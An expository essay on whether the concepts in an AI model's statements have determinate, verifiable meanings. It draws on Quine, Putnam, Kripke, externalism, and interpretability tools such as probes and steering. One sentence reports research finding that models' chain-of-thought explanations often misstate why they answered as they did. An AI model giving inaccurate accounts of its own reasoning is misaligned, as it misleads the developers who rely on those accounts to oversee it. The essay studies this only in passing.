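# Whether an AI system's stated concepts have determinate meanings its developers can verify

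## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products, answer in ordinary sentences that people act on. A model working for a laboratory might write "The sample contains water". When a user asks about an earlier reply, it might write "I was uncertain about that answer". Asked whether 91 is prime, it might write "91 is not prime", which is correct, since 91 is 7 times 13. The key words in these sentences stand for different kinds of things. "Water" stands for a substance that anyone with the right equipment can test for. "Uncertain" stands for a state of the speaker, if it stands for anything when a model uses it. "Prime" stands for a property of numbers, which are abstract and can't be physically tested.

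Philosophers have long argued about what connects words to what they stand for, mostly with human speakers in mind. The question has practical importance for language models, because the companies that build them want to know how far to rely on their statements. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, ask whether the words in ChatGPT's English mean the same as the words a person uses with a friend or colleague. They argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. If nobody knows what a model counts as harm, its endorsement of "avoid harm" commits it to very little.

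### Determinacy and verifiability

This topic raises two questions that can have different answers. Determinacy is whether there is a fact about what a word means when the model uses it. Verifiability is whether the developers can find out if there is such a fact and what it is.

If there is a fact about what an AI system means by "uncertain" and its developers can find it, they know what the statement "I was uncertain about that answer" reports. If "uncertain" turned out to stand for a near-even split of the model's probabilities between two answers, for example, they could check the statement by looking up the probabilities. If the fact exists but the developers cannot find it, the statement is still true or false, but they cannot tell a false report about one thing from a true report about another. Relying on the statement is then risky, though better instruments might reduce the risk.

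If there is no fact about which meaning is correct, and the developers can show this, they can stop looking for one. They can then use the sentence only where all the candidate meanings agree, or train the model further until its use of the word narrows. Their position is worse if there is no fact and they cannot show it, because they go on measuring, and each result that seems to confirm a reading only reflects the reading they started from. This case may look to them just like one in which the fact is hidden, but it calls for a different response because better instruments would not help.

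### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

A question is underdetermined when it has an answer that the available evidence does not single out, and indeterminate when there is no fact that would answer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of somebody who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. A person who knows only this can rule out six oranges but cannot tell whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Looking in the bag would settle that question, so it is only underdetermined. If the shopper paid with a single ten-dollar note, the question of which two of the ten dollars bought the first orange is indeterminate. No receipt or camera could settle it, because there is no fact to find.

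Underdetermination can be temporary, or it can survive all possible evidence. Philosophers disagree about the permanent kind. If two readings of a word fit everything anyone could ever observe, some conclude that no fact makes one correct rather than the other, while others reply that there may be such a fact that no one could observe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes a puzzle from Peter Unger and Peter Geach in which a speaker points at a cloud and calls it "that". No rule settles which of the droplets at the edge belong to the cloud, so it seems that nothing settles exactly which object the speaker picked out. One possible reply is that there is an exact answer on each occasion, but people are hardly ever in a position to know it. For most purposes the dispute is harmless, since "That is drifting east" is true of every candidate. A developer could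 accept similar imprecision in "water", for example about how much dissolved salt a sample may contain, but it would be a more serious problem if the candidate meanings differed on ordinary samples.

### Reference and concept

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing, kind, state or number it stands for. People can refer to the same thing while holding different beliefs about it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one speaker thinks of David Cameron as the British prime minister who called the Brexit referendum, and Samantha Cameron thinks of him as her husband, but they are talking about the same man. A speaker may be able to refer to someone while knowing almost nothing about him. Somebody who has only overheard the name "Feynman" can ask "Who is Feynman?", and the question is about Feynman. Disagreement requires shared reference, so a chemist and a small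 child can disagree about water only if both are talking about water.

A concept is what a word expresses and what a thinker or system uses to sort cases and draw inferences. Philosophers disagree about whether concepts are mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects, the three main options set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005). On the ability view, having the concept CAT might amount to telling cats from other things and drawing certain inferences about them. This view suits the study of machines because researchers can test whether a machine sorts and infers in these ways without first deciding whether it has a mind.

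Two concepts can share one referent. George Orwell and Eric Blair were the same man, yet "Orwell is Blair" can teach a reader something that "Orwell is Orwell" can't. A single word can also express two concepts. Rane and colleagues give the example of an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist who both use the word "motion", the Aristotelian to explain changes of quality and the Newtonian to explain the flight of projectiles. A developer reading a model's fluent English is somewhat like one of these physicists listening to the other, and may not know whether they disagree about one thing or are talking about two.

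### How a language model works

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. Tokens may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no clear meaning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that bring in information from the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The model uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model then picks a token,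 adds it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one position in its input. Activations change with every input, but the weights (the strengths of the connections between the network's units) stay fixed while the model runs.

Training sets a model's weights. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Later, in reinforcement learning, developers reward outputs they want and penalise others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rewards for answers that people prefer from rewards for answers that a check can confirm, as in mathematics or code. The difference between the two stages matters for meaning because predicting text ties a word to the way people have used it, while reinforcement learning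 also pushes the model towards whatever use earns reward, which may not match how people use the word. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

Nobody enters the meanings of a model's concepts by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, observes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Researchers therefore have to investigate what a model has learned, and two of their tools come up repeatedly.

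A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from activations. To look for a concept of cats, they record activations for inputs with and without cats, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds, the information is available in the activations, but the model may not use it. A probe can also score well by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers guard against this with control tasks that give words random labels. If a probe learns the random labels just as easily, its success is little evidence about the concept. To test whether the model uses the information, Elazar and colleagues took the direction that a probe had found, removed it from the activations and measured how much the model's performance changed.

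Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. The weights don't change, and the later layers process the altered activations, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. One method in *From Weights to Activations* (2026) is to run the model on contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtract one set of activations from the other, and add the difference to the model's activations as it generates text.

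Researchers learn more by both probing a network's activations and altering them than by probing alone. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) discusses a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Their probes could read from the activations whether a black tile lay on a given square, such as e4. When researchers altered the activations so that the probe read white instead of black, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is good evidence that the network used the information. The researchers could also check the probe's readings against the actual board. It is much harder to say what a probe for "uncertain" should be checked against.

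### What access to every number leaves open

Developers can read every weight and activation in their model, and can rerun it on the same input with a single number changed to see the effect. Nobody can do this with a human speaker. In 1974, the American philosopher David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and had to work out from them what Karl believed, wanted and meant. Lewis did not consider this a task anyone could really face. Chalmers argues that it comes close to being one for AI systems, because near-complete knowledge of the computation is available.

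A record of activations can show that a pattern appears in certain circumstances and has certain effects, but it takes a theory of meaning to conclude that the pattern stands for water. According to Chalmers, many such theories draw on information or on use. Information concerns what causes a state, so a pattern that reliably appears when cats are present represents cats. Use concerns what the state goes on to cause. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither is enough alone. Information works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as addition, while use handles abstract concepts better but often leaves several possible meanings. If that is right, it will probably be harder to determine what a system means by "prime" than what it means by "water".

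Rane and colleagues cite the failure of an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. Whether the classifier was wrong to label a snowy field with no wolf in it "wolf" depends on the theory of meaning, even though the numbers inside the network are the same on either theory. If a label means whatever reliably triggers it, "wolf" meant snow and the classifier was right. It was wrong if the label meant what "wolf" means in the engineers' English.

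Some of what fixes meaning may lie outside the network. If Hilary Putnam was right that the reference of "water" depends on the liquid in the speaker's surroundings, then the word could refer to different liquids for two models with identical weights but different surroundings, and developers would need facts about the world as well as the model.

A model's chain of thought doesn't avoid these problems, even though it is in plain English. Chalmers cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues in which such text was often an inaccurate account of why a model had given its answer. Even a perfectly accurate chain of thought would still consist of the model's words, and the question of what those words stand for would remain. The same question arises for natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English descriptions.

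### The positions and the points of dispute

Quine, Putnam and Kripke each gave an argument that nothing settles what a word stands for. Externalists answer that a community and its history help to settle it. Mandelkern and Linzen apply this answer to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), arguing that the history of the text a model learns from may be enough. Interpretationists hold that the best overall interpretation of a system determines what it means. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the stricter view that words have no meaning without a speaker's intentions and other attitudes. Platonists and nominalists disagree over words such as "prime", because Platonists believe in abstract things that exist independently of minds, outside space and time, and nominalists deny that there are any. Experiments bear on four points on which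 these positions differ: whether anyone can check a model's words for its own states against those states, whether incompatible readings of a model can fit it equally well, whether words keep their ordinary meaning through training, and whether past use shows which rule a model follows.

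## The case that nothing settles what a word refers to

Between 1960 and 1982 the American philosophers W. V. O. Quine, Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke each published an argument that the facts do not determine what words stand for. Each took the facts that might settle a word's meaning and constructed a rival meaning that fits them equally well. Only Quine accepted the conclusion. Putnam used his argument against a theory that he thought led to it, and Kripke was presenting a problem he had found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work.

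### The field linguist

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist translating a language that no outsider has ever learned. The linguist can observe only what happens around the speakers and how they respond. A rabbit runs past, somebody says "Gavagai", and the linguist provisionally translates this as "Rabbit".

To test it, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether people agree. The linguist must first work out which of their words means "yes". If they answer questions with "Evet" and "Yok", the linguist can repeat people's own statements back to them, and the word they usually reply with is probably "yes". A word for "not" is then fairly easy to find, because it turns a short sentence that people accept into one they reject. So Quine thought that behaviour settles quite a lot. In time the linguist can be confident that people agree to "Gavagai?" in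 exactly the situations where English speakers would agree to "Rabbit?".

But this doesn't show which things "gavagai" is true of. It could be true of rabbits, of rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life), or of undetached rabbit parts. It could also be a name for the single scattered object that all the world's rabbits make up, or for the abstract property of rabbithood. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of a rabbit and at a part of one.

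The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. To ask this, the linguist must first translate "is the same as" into the local language. If the chosen expression does mean "is the same as", a "yes" rules out rabbit parts, since the ear and the foot are different parts. But if it means "belongs to the same rabbit as", "yes" is also the right answer about parts. Quine claims that the linguist can keep any of the readings of "gavagai" by adjusting the translation of "same", plurals and the other small words used to count and identify things. The evidence therefore bears on all these translations together, not on "gavagai" alone.

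### Translation and reference

Quine drew two conclusions that later writers often merge. The first, the inscrutability of reference, is about terms. A linguist can know that "Gavagai", used as a complete sentence, amounts to "There's a rabbit", and still have nothing to settle whether the term "gavagai" applies to rabbits, rabbit stages or rabbit parts. The second, the indeterminacy of translation, is Quine's claim about whole sentences that two linguists could write translation manuals that both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet translate the same sentence into English sentences that aren't even roughly equivalent.

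Quine expected rival translations to diverge little for sentences closely tied to what people see and hear, such as "Gavagai", and much more for theoretical ones. He held that several incompatible theories of physics might fit every observation anyone could ever make. Suppose the speakers have a physical theory of their own, and the linguist has matched all their observation sentences with English ones. If two English theories agree on every observation, the linguist can translate the speakers' theory as either of them, and according to Quine, no fact makes one the right translation.

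Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, applies the gavagai argument to neural networks and treats the two conclusions as one problem. His example is the image classifier that attached "wolf" to snow. This is a weaker case than Quine's, because a developer can test whether the label refers to wolves or snow by running the classifier on a photograph of an empty snowfield. No photograph could similarly separate a wolf from a stage of a wolf, since any photograph that shows one shows the other. Demichelis also suggests that "gavagai" might mean the rabbit's ears or whiskers, but a rabbit with its head down a burrow would help rule those out.

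Rane and colleagues conclude from the same argument that language underdetermines meaning and that developers should look for a conceptual structure that people and models share. Their recommendation depends on there being something to find behind the use of the words. Quine denied this, at least where two readings fit all the behaviour equally well.

Quine's later essay "Ontological Relativity" gives an example from a real language, Japanese. To say "five oxen", a speaker uses a number word, a classifier for animals and a noun. A translator can attach the classifier to the number, so that together they mean "five" in a form used for counting animals, and the noun is then true of each ox. Or the translator can attach the classifier to the noun. The noun then works like "cattle" in "five head of cattle" and refers to the whole mass of cattle. The phrase means "five oxen" either way, but the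 noun applies to different things.

The same essay introduces proxy functions, rules that pair every object a theory is about with another object and never give two objects the same partner. The theorist then reinterprets every name to stand for the partner of whatever it stood for before, and every predicate to be true of the partners of the things it was true of before. Quine later used the example of an object's cosmic complement, the entire universe except that object. If "rabbit" is true of the complements of rabbits and "is running" is true of the complements of running things, then "A rabbit is running" is true in the same circumstances as before.

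Proxy functions are more general than the gavagai case. The linguist who chose rabbit parts had to reinterpret "same", but with a proxy function "same" can keep its meaning because different objects always have different partners. The method works for any language, including the linguist's own. An English speaker can't settle the matter by insisting that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, because a proxy function reinterprets both occurrences of the word. Quine concluded that saying what a word refers to makes sense only relative to a background language that the speaker takes for granted.

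### Putnam's permutation of the world's objects

Putnam made a similar argument by reshuffling the objects that a language's words already refer to. For example, on the ordinary interpretation, "Rome" refers to Rome, "Oslo" to Oslo and "Lima" to Lima, and "is in Europe" is true of Rome and Oslo. On the reshuffled interpretation, "Rome" refers to Oslo, "Oslo" to Lima and "Lima" to Rome.

If only the names were reinterpreted, "Oslo is in Europe" would become false, because it would be about Lima. So the new interpretation also changes the predicate's extension, the set of things it is true of. The old extension contained Rome and Oslo. The reshuffle sends Rome to Oslo and Oslo to Lima, so the new extension contains Oslo and Lima. Lima is still in South America, but the sentence stays true because "is in Europe" now applies to a set of cities that isn't based on continent.

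| Sentence | Ordinary interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Rome is in Europe" | Rome is in the set {Rome, Oslo}: true | Oslo is in the set {Oslo, Lima}: true |
| "Oslo is in Europe" | Oslo is in the set {Rome, Oslo}: true | Lima is in the set {Oslo, Lima}: true |
| "Lima is in Europe" | Lima is not in the set {Rome, Oslo}: false | Rome is not in the set {Oslo, Lima}: false |

More complicated sentences keep their truth values too. "Exactly two of the cities are in Europe" is still true, because the new set also has two members. "Rome is Oslo" is still false, because it now means that Oslo is Lima. For "is north of", the reshuffle applies to pairs of cities. "Oslo is north of Rome" was true because the old relation held between Oslo and Rome, in that order. It is still true because the names now refer to Lima and Oslo, and the new relation holds between those cities in that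 order.

To prove this in general, let p be the reshuffle, and suppose the name *a* used to refer to an object x and the predicate *F* used to apply to the members of a set S. "*a* is *F*" was true if x was in S. Now *a* refers to p(x) and *F* applies to the members of p(S), the set of objects p sends the members of S to, so the sentence is true if p(x) is in p(S). Since p never sends two objects to the same object, p(x) is in p(S) exactly when x is in S. The truth values of sentences with "not", "and", "all" and "some" depend on simple cases like this one, so they stay the same too.

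A critic might reply that the interpretations agree only about how things actually are, and would come apart if the facts were different. Putnam built an example to meet this objection in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), using the sentence "A cat is on a mat". His reinterpretation depends on the circumstances:

- If some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" applies to trees.
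- If some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their ordinary meanings.
- If no cat is on a mat, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" applies to quarks.

In the first two cases the sentence is true on both interpretations. In the last it is false on both, because cherries don't sit on quarks. The sentence therefore has the same truth value on both interpretations in every possible situation, even though "cat" often refers to cherries on the new one.

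The philosopher Azzouni notes that Putnam always began by discussing two kinds of constraint on reference. Theoretical constraints require certain sentences to be true, such as those of the best scientific theory. Operational constraints tie sentences to observations, so that people accept "The sample contains water" when a test gives a particular result. A reinterpretation that preserves the truth value of every sentence satisfies both. A developer therefore couldn't rule out any such reinterpretation by checking a model's statements about water against a laboratory instrument, no matter how many checks they made.

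According to PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, Putnam was attacking metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world consists of objects independent of thought and that words correspond to them in one definite way. He didn't believe that "cat" might refer to cherries, but he thought realism led to this kind of radical indeterminacy, and he took the absurdity of the result as a reason to reject realism. Realists have replied that causes tie words to things. Putnam answered that a theory of causes is "just more theory" that can itself be reinterpreted. David Lewis replied that some classes of things are natural and others arbitrary, a position van Fraassen (1997) examines in *Putnam's Paradox*. Putnam also gave versions of the argument based on theorems of mathematical logic, which matter most for words about numbers.

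### Plus and quus

The argument in Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) is about which rule a person is following. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke presented the argument and its accompanying solution as an account of how Wittgenstein's thinking had struck him, and endorsed neither.

Suppose that somebody has never added numbers as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 plus 57. She answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that this is the answer that fits what she meant by "plus" in the past. Perhaps she meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

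x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.

For every sum she has done so far, the two functions give the same result. Both 40 plus 50 and 40 quus 50 are 90. They differ for 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 but quus gives 5 because 68 is not less than 57. If she meant quus all along, she should answer 5 to keep using the word in the same way.

The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, and asks what fact about the speaker makes it true that she meant addition by "plus". Most adults have added numbers larger than 57, but Feser (2012) says in *Kripke contra computationalism* that everyone has some limit beyond which they have never calculated, and that the sceptic can define quus with that limit instead of 57.

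She may answer that she had learned a method rather than generalising from examples. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, when it gives 5. If she defines "count" in other words, the sceptic can reinterpret those too. Remembering that she thought "I mean plus, not quus" doesn't help either, because the sceptic can ask what "plus" meant in that thought.

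Kripke allowed a speaker to appeal to any fact, including private facts about her own mind, to show that she means addition by "plus". This makes his argument harder to escape than Quine's, which depends on limiting the evidence to behaviour. One remaining option is to say that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state of mind that nothing else explains. Kripke found this mysterious, since a finite state would somehow have to cover infinitely many sums. This option would also be of little use to developers, who could not identify such a state from any other facts about a network.

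### The reply from dispositions

The obvious reply to the sceptic is that she meant addition because she would have said 125 if anyone had asked her for 68 plus 57. This reply appeals to her dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way if something happens, as glass tends to break when dropped. It is a good reply to the original puzzle because dispositions cover questions that nobody has asked.

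Kripke objected that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. A version of quus that differs from addition only for such numbers also fits all her dispositions. Her defender can say that she would give the correct sum if she had unlimited memory and time. Kripke replied that nobody knows what a person with a brain enlarged in this way would do. If the defender adds that this person would go on doing what she had meant by "plus", he assumes there is a fact about what she meant, which is what he was supposed to supply.

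He also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will add 68 and 57 and answer 115. If her dispositions fix what she means, then 115 is the correct value of the function she means, and she has made no mistake. To avoid this, a defender of the dispositional view has to leave out the dispositions that lead to errors, but can't tell which those are without first deciding that she means addition.

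The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists another problem besides these two, which is that meaning is normative. What a person means by "plus" determines what she ought to answer when asked to add, but her dispositions determine only what she will answer.

The objection from finitude is probably the weaker of Kripke's two main ones. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that scientists accept laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would happen if a gas really were ideal. It isn't obvious why someone describing a person's arithmetic may not idealise in the same way. The objection from error is harder to answer because the theorist must also justify choosing one idealisation over another. If a person sometimes forgets to carry, a theorist could set those failures aside as lapses and conclude that she means addition. But the theorist could also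 treat the procedure without carrying as the ideal and count the times she does carry as lapses.

### Kripke on machines

Kripke argued that even a machine, whose workings engineers can inspect, would not settle what a word refers to. Feser explains that Kripke hinted at the argument in a footnote to his book and developed it in unpublished lectures, which the philosopher Jeff Buechner later described. Feser's account draws on Buechner's.

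If a calculator that has always given correct sums answers 5 to 68 plus 57, it has malfunctioned only if it was supposed to add. If it was running a program for quus, 5 was the correct output and 125 would have been a malfunction. The physical facts, such as a stuck gear or a melted component, are the same in both cases, and whether they count as a fault depends on which program the machine was running.

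Real computers show how the two descriptions can compete. A processor that stores each number in eight bits can represent only 0 to 255 and starts again from 0 after that, so it gives 44 (300 minus 256) for 200 plus 100. Engineers usually say that the processor adds and that this result is an overflow. They could equally say that it perfectly performs a different operation, addition modulo 256. Both descriptions fit the wiring, and engineers choose between them by what the device is for.

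Someone who says that the machine fixes the function may mean the program or the physical device. As an abstract set of instructions, a program determines an answer for every pair of numbers. But something has to make it true that this device is running that program, and the device can match it only imperfectly. A printed copy of the code doesn't establish which program the device is running, because the sceptic can ask what the symbols in the code mean. Appealing to what the machine would have done if it hadn't malfunctioned doesn't help either, because this again assumes which outputs are malfunctions.

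People normally settle such questions by asking the programmer. Feser responds that this puts the answer in the programmer's mind and outside the machine. Asking helps even less with a language model, because its developers chose the training procedure but nobody wrote a routine for "plus". The developers might say that training selected for addition, much as some philosophers say that evolution selected for certain ways of thinking. Buechner objects to the evolutionary claim on the grounds that for any program natural selection might have favoured, another has the same survival value. Similarly, a quus-like rule that differs from addition only on sums outside the training data would earn the same score in training. Researchers can test which of these rules a model is likely to learn, but that is a separate question.

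*Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the usual definition of physical computation survives Kripke's criticisms and is not circular. If that is right, developers can say that a circuit adds without appealing to anyone's intentions. They would still have to explain how the circuit's operation gives the model's word "plus" its meaning.

### The sceptical solution

Kripke calls a reply "straight" if it finds the missing fact. On his reading, Wittgenstein instead offers a sceptical solution, accepting that there is no such fact and explaining how people can go on talking about meaning without it. The explanation covers when people are entitled to say "She means addition by 'plus'" and what they gain by saying it, rather than what would make it true.

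A teacher says that a child has learned to add once the child's answers agree with the teacher's often enough. If the child then says that 68 plus 57 is 5, the teacher corrects her. If she keeps giving answers like that, people stop saying that she means addition by "plus". The practice is useful because it helps people know whom they can rely on. A customer who knows that a grocer can add, for example, can predict what the grocer will charge. The practice requires a community whose members mostly agree, and it makes no sense for a person considered in isolation.

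According to Kripke's solution, people call 125 correct and treat those who disagree as mistaken, and nothing deeper supports the practice. Kripke doesn't define the correct answer as whatever most people would give, because that would be the dispositional reply again, with a community in place of the individual.

Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, objects that a community can no more secure objective meaning than a lone speaker can. The community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask whether all its members meant "quus". The sceptical solution offers no further standard that would show the whole community to be wrong. Wittgenstein may have been content with that, but it won't satisfy anyone who wanted a fact about what "plus" means.

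A developer could apply the same practice to a language model. If the model's sums agree with people's, the developer is entitled to say that it means addition, and can withdraw this if it starts to answer strangely. The practice gives reasonable grounds for treating the model in a certain way, such as relying on its arithmetic, but the developer hasn't discovered any further fact about the model.

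### Whether the arguments prove too much

These arguments apply equally to people and machines. If they show that a model's word "water" has no determinate reference, they show the same about a chemist's. Kripke's sceptic also claims that nobody ever means anything by their words, which would make his own claim meaningless. Many critics conclude that at least one premise must be false, although this doesn't show which one.

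Quine thought that ordinary talk of reference works perfectly well inside a language people already share, and denied only that there was a further fact behind it. His arguments give developers no reason to distrust models more than people. If something does fix what a chemist means by "water", developers have to find out whether the model has it too. The model might have it if meaning depends on a connection with other speakers, and might lack it if meaning depends on the speaker's intentions.

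A second criticism, from Noam Chomsky, concerns Quine's evidence. Quine believed that people learn language from others' observable behaviour, and that there can be nothing more to meaning than such behaviour reveals. Chomsky objected that theories in every science go beyond their evidence. Physicists don't conclude that there is no fact about electrons, so it isn't clear why linguists should conclude that there is no fact about "gavagai". Quine replied that translation is different because rival translation manuals would fit equally well even if someone knew the whole truth about physics. That reply persuades only those who already agree that, if there were facts about meaning, the physical facts would have to single out one manual.

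Other critics have argued that behaviour rules out more interpretations than Quine thought. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, mentions proposed counterexamples from Gareth Evans and Fodor, along with attempts to repair Quine's claim. One test in the spirit of Evans's objection uses a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" is true of undetached rabbit parts, speakers should agree that a white gavagai is present, because the foot is white. If they refuse, this counts against the reading. Quine's defender can save the reading by translating the speakers' word for "white" as "part of a white animal", but then needs another translation for when speakers apply the word to snow.

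Such repairs make the translation more and more complicated. This counts heavily against it if a simpler manual is more likely to be correct. Quine thought simplicity was a practical reason for choosing a manual, but gave no evidence of a fact about which manual was correct.

### What a developer gains by looking inside

Developers of language models can examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour, so interpretability research may give them evidence that the field linguist lacked. This could make some difference to the argument about rabbits. If a network tracks an animal while it is hidden behind a bush and treats the animal that comes out as the same one, that is some evidence that the network represents lasting animals. But an activation pattern that occurs whenever a rabbit is present also occurs whenever a rabbit stage is present, so someone who accepts Quine's conclusion will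 say that the network might be linking a series of rabbit stages instead.

In Kripke's case, inspecting the network supplies facts about its dispositions, a kind of fact he had already considered. If the program running the model chooses tokens deterministically, the weights determine the model's output for every input it can accept. This gives us a complete record of its dispositions, which nobody has for a human being. The record is still finite, because the model can accept only a limited amount of text and some numbers are too long to fit. It also includes the model's mistakes. If the model answers 115 to 68 plus 57, its activations may show that it failed to carry, but they don't show that it was supposed to carry.

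On this view, even a better probe could not reveal what "plus" really means to a model, because there is no such fact to find. Probes would still be useful for predicting what the model will do. How much the indeterminacy matters in practice depends on the rival meaning. A permuted reading preserves the truth value of every sentence, so a laboratory that acts on "The sample contains water" will never go wrong because the model's words have permuted referents. A quus-like reading eventually gives a different answer from the ordinary one. Developers can rule out any particular quus-like reading by testing a case where the two differ, but no finite set of tests rules out all of them. A model's use of "uncertain" could match the ordinary meaning in every case its developers have tried and differ from it in a case that a user brings.

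## The case that words take their reference from a community and its history

Externalists hold that what a person's word stands for depends partly on whom she learned it from and on what those people were dealing with when they used it. The classic case for this view is in Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970 and published as a book in 1980, and Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Kripke and Putnam also constructed two of the sceptical arguments about meaning.

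### Names and chains of use

Kripke argued against a theory he attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, on which a speaker associates a description with each name and the name refers to whatever fits it. "Aristotle", for example, might refer to whoever taught Alexander the Great. John Searle had since loosened the theory so that the referent had to fit only most of a cluster of descriptions.

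Kripke objected that people can refer to someone even when the description they associate with the name is false or fits other people too. Many people know only that Cicero was a Roman orator, which doesn't distinguish him from other Roman orators, yet they refer to Cicero. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb has a false belief about Einstein, but the description theory implies that the belief is about whoever did invent the bomb, or about nobody.

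Kripke offered a different picture with two stages. First, somebody names a thing by pointing at it or describing it, as parents name a baby. Other people then pick up the name and pass it on. A speaker who has never met the person named and can't remember where she heard of him can still refer to him, because the chain of speakers leads back to him. Kripke added the condition that whoever receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. In his example, someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Much of the dispute about language models is about this condition.

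He thought that words for natural kinds, such as "gold", work the same way. An imaginary first speaker picks out some samples and uses "gold" for the substance that all or nearly all of them consist of. Later speakers inherit the word. They can be wrong to call a lump of metal gold even if it passes every test they know, because it is gold only if it is the same substance as the samples.

### Water, elms and beeches

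Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, his abbreviation for a chemical composition other than H2O. People can't tell it from water in everyday use. The inhabitants speak what sounds like English and call this liquid "water".

An English speaker and her twin on Twin Earth, living before either planet has modern chemistry, have the same beliefs about what they call "water" and would say the same things about it. Yet the English speaker's word refers to H2O and her twin's refers to XYZ, so the English speaker would be wrong if she visited Twin Earth, pointed at a lake and said "That's water". The words refer to different things because the two communities have been drinking and talking about different liquids. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen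 respond to the objection that "water" came to refer to H2O only when chemists worked out its composition. They reply that chemists discovered what water was and did not change what the word meant.

Putnam's other example is a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech. If she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when she uses it. Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which some members of a community learn to tell the trees apart and the others rely on them when using the words.

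### From human text to a model's words

People often object that a model's words don't refer to anything because the model receives only strings of symbols, and strings don't determine what they stand for. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point with an imagined octopus that learns to imitate English by eavesdropping on people on land. They argued that it wouldn't know what "coconut" meant because it couldn't connect the word to anything ashore.

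Mandelkern and Linzen reply with the case of Luke, a student whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a sentence stating that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, whereas ants that traced the same sentence in sand would say nothing about anyone. Luke refers to Peano because his use of the name leads back, through the people who used it before him, to Peano. Knowledge of Peano can't explain the difference, because Luke has none, and his one substantial belief fits Gödel better.

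Now suppose a language model learns from the same text and produces the same sentence. People wrote that text, and their use of "Peano" also leads back to Peano. The model has no access to this history, but neither does Luke, who thinks the name leads back to whoever proved incompleteness. If the model is connected to that history as Luke is, its word refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that it is, but they count it in the model's favour that it uses language much as people do. They ask only whether the model's words refer, not whether the model itself refers to anything.

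They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he learned to use the screen well, most people would accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano. The example supports the argument less than it may seem to, because Izzy is human and readers will assume that he has intentions.

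In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Koch tries to show that a model can refer without any intentions. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. He thinks the purpose of Kripke's condition is to secure continuity between other people's use of a name and the new speaker's use, which the aardvark case lacks. Once people know a name, they rarely think about preserving its reference, and they go on referring unless they decide to use it differently. Continuity therefore needs securing only when a speaker first borrows the name. Koch argues that training does this for a language model, as an intention does for a person, because developers build the model to use words as its training text uses them. He extends the argument to "water", "tiger" and "electron", which people pass on in the same way as names, and to social terms such as "money".

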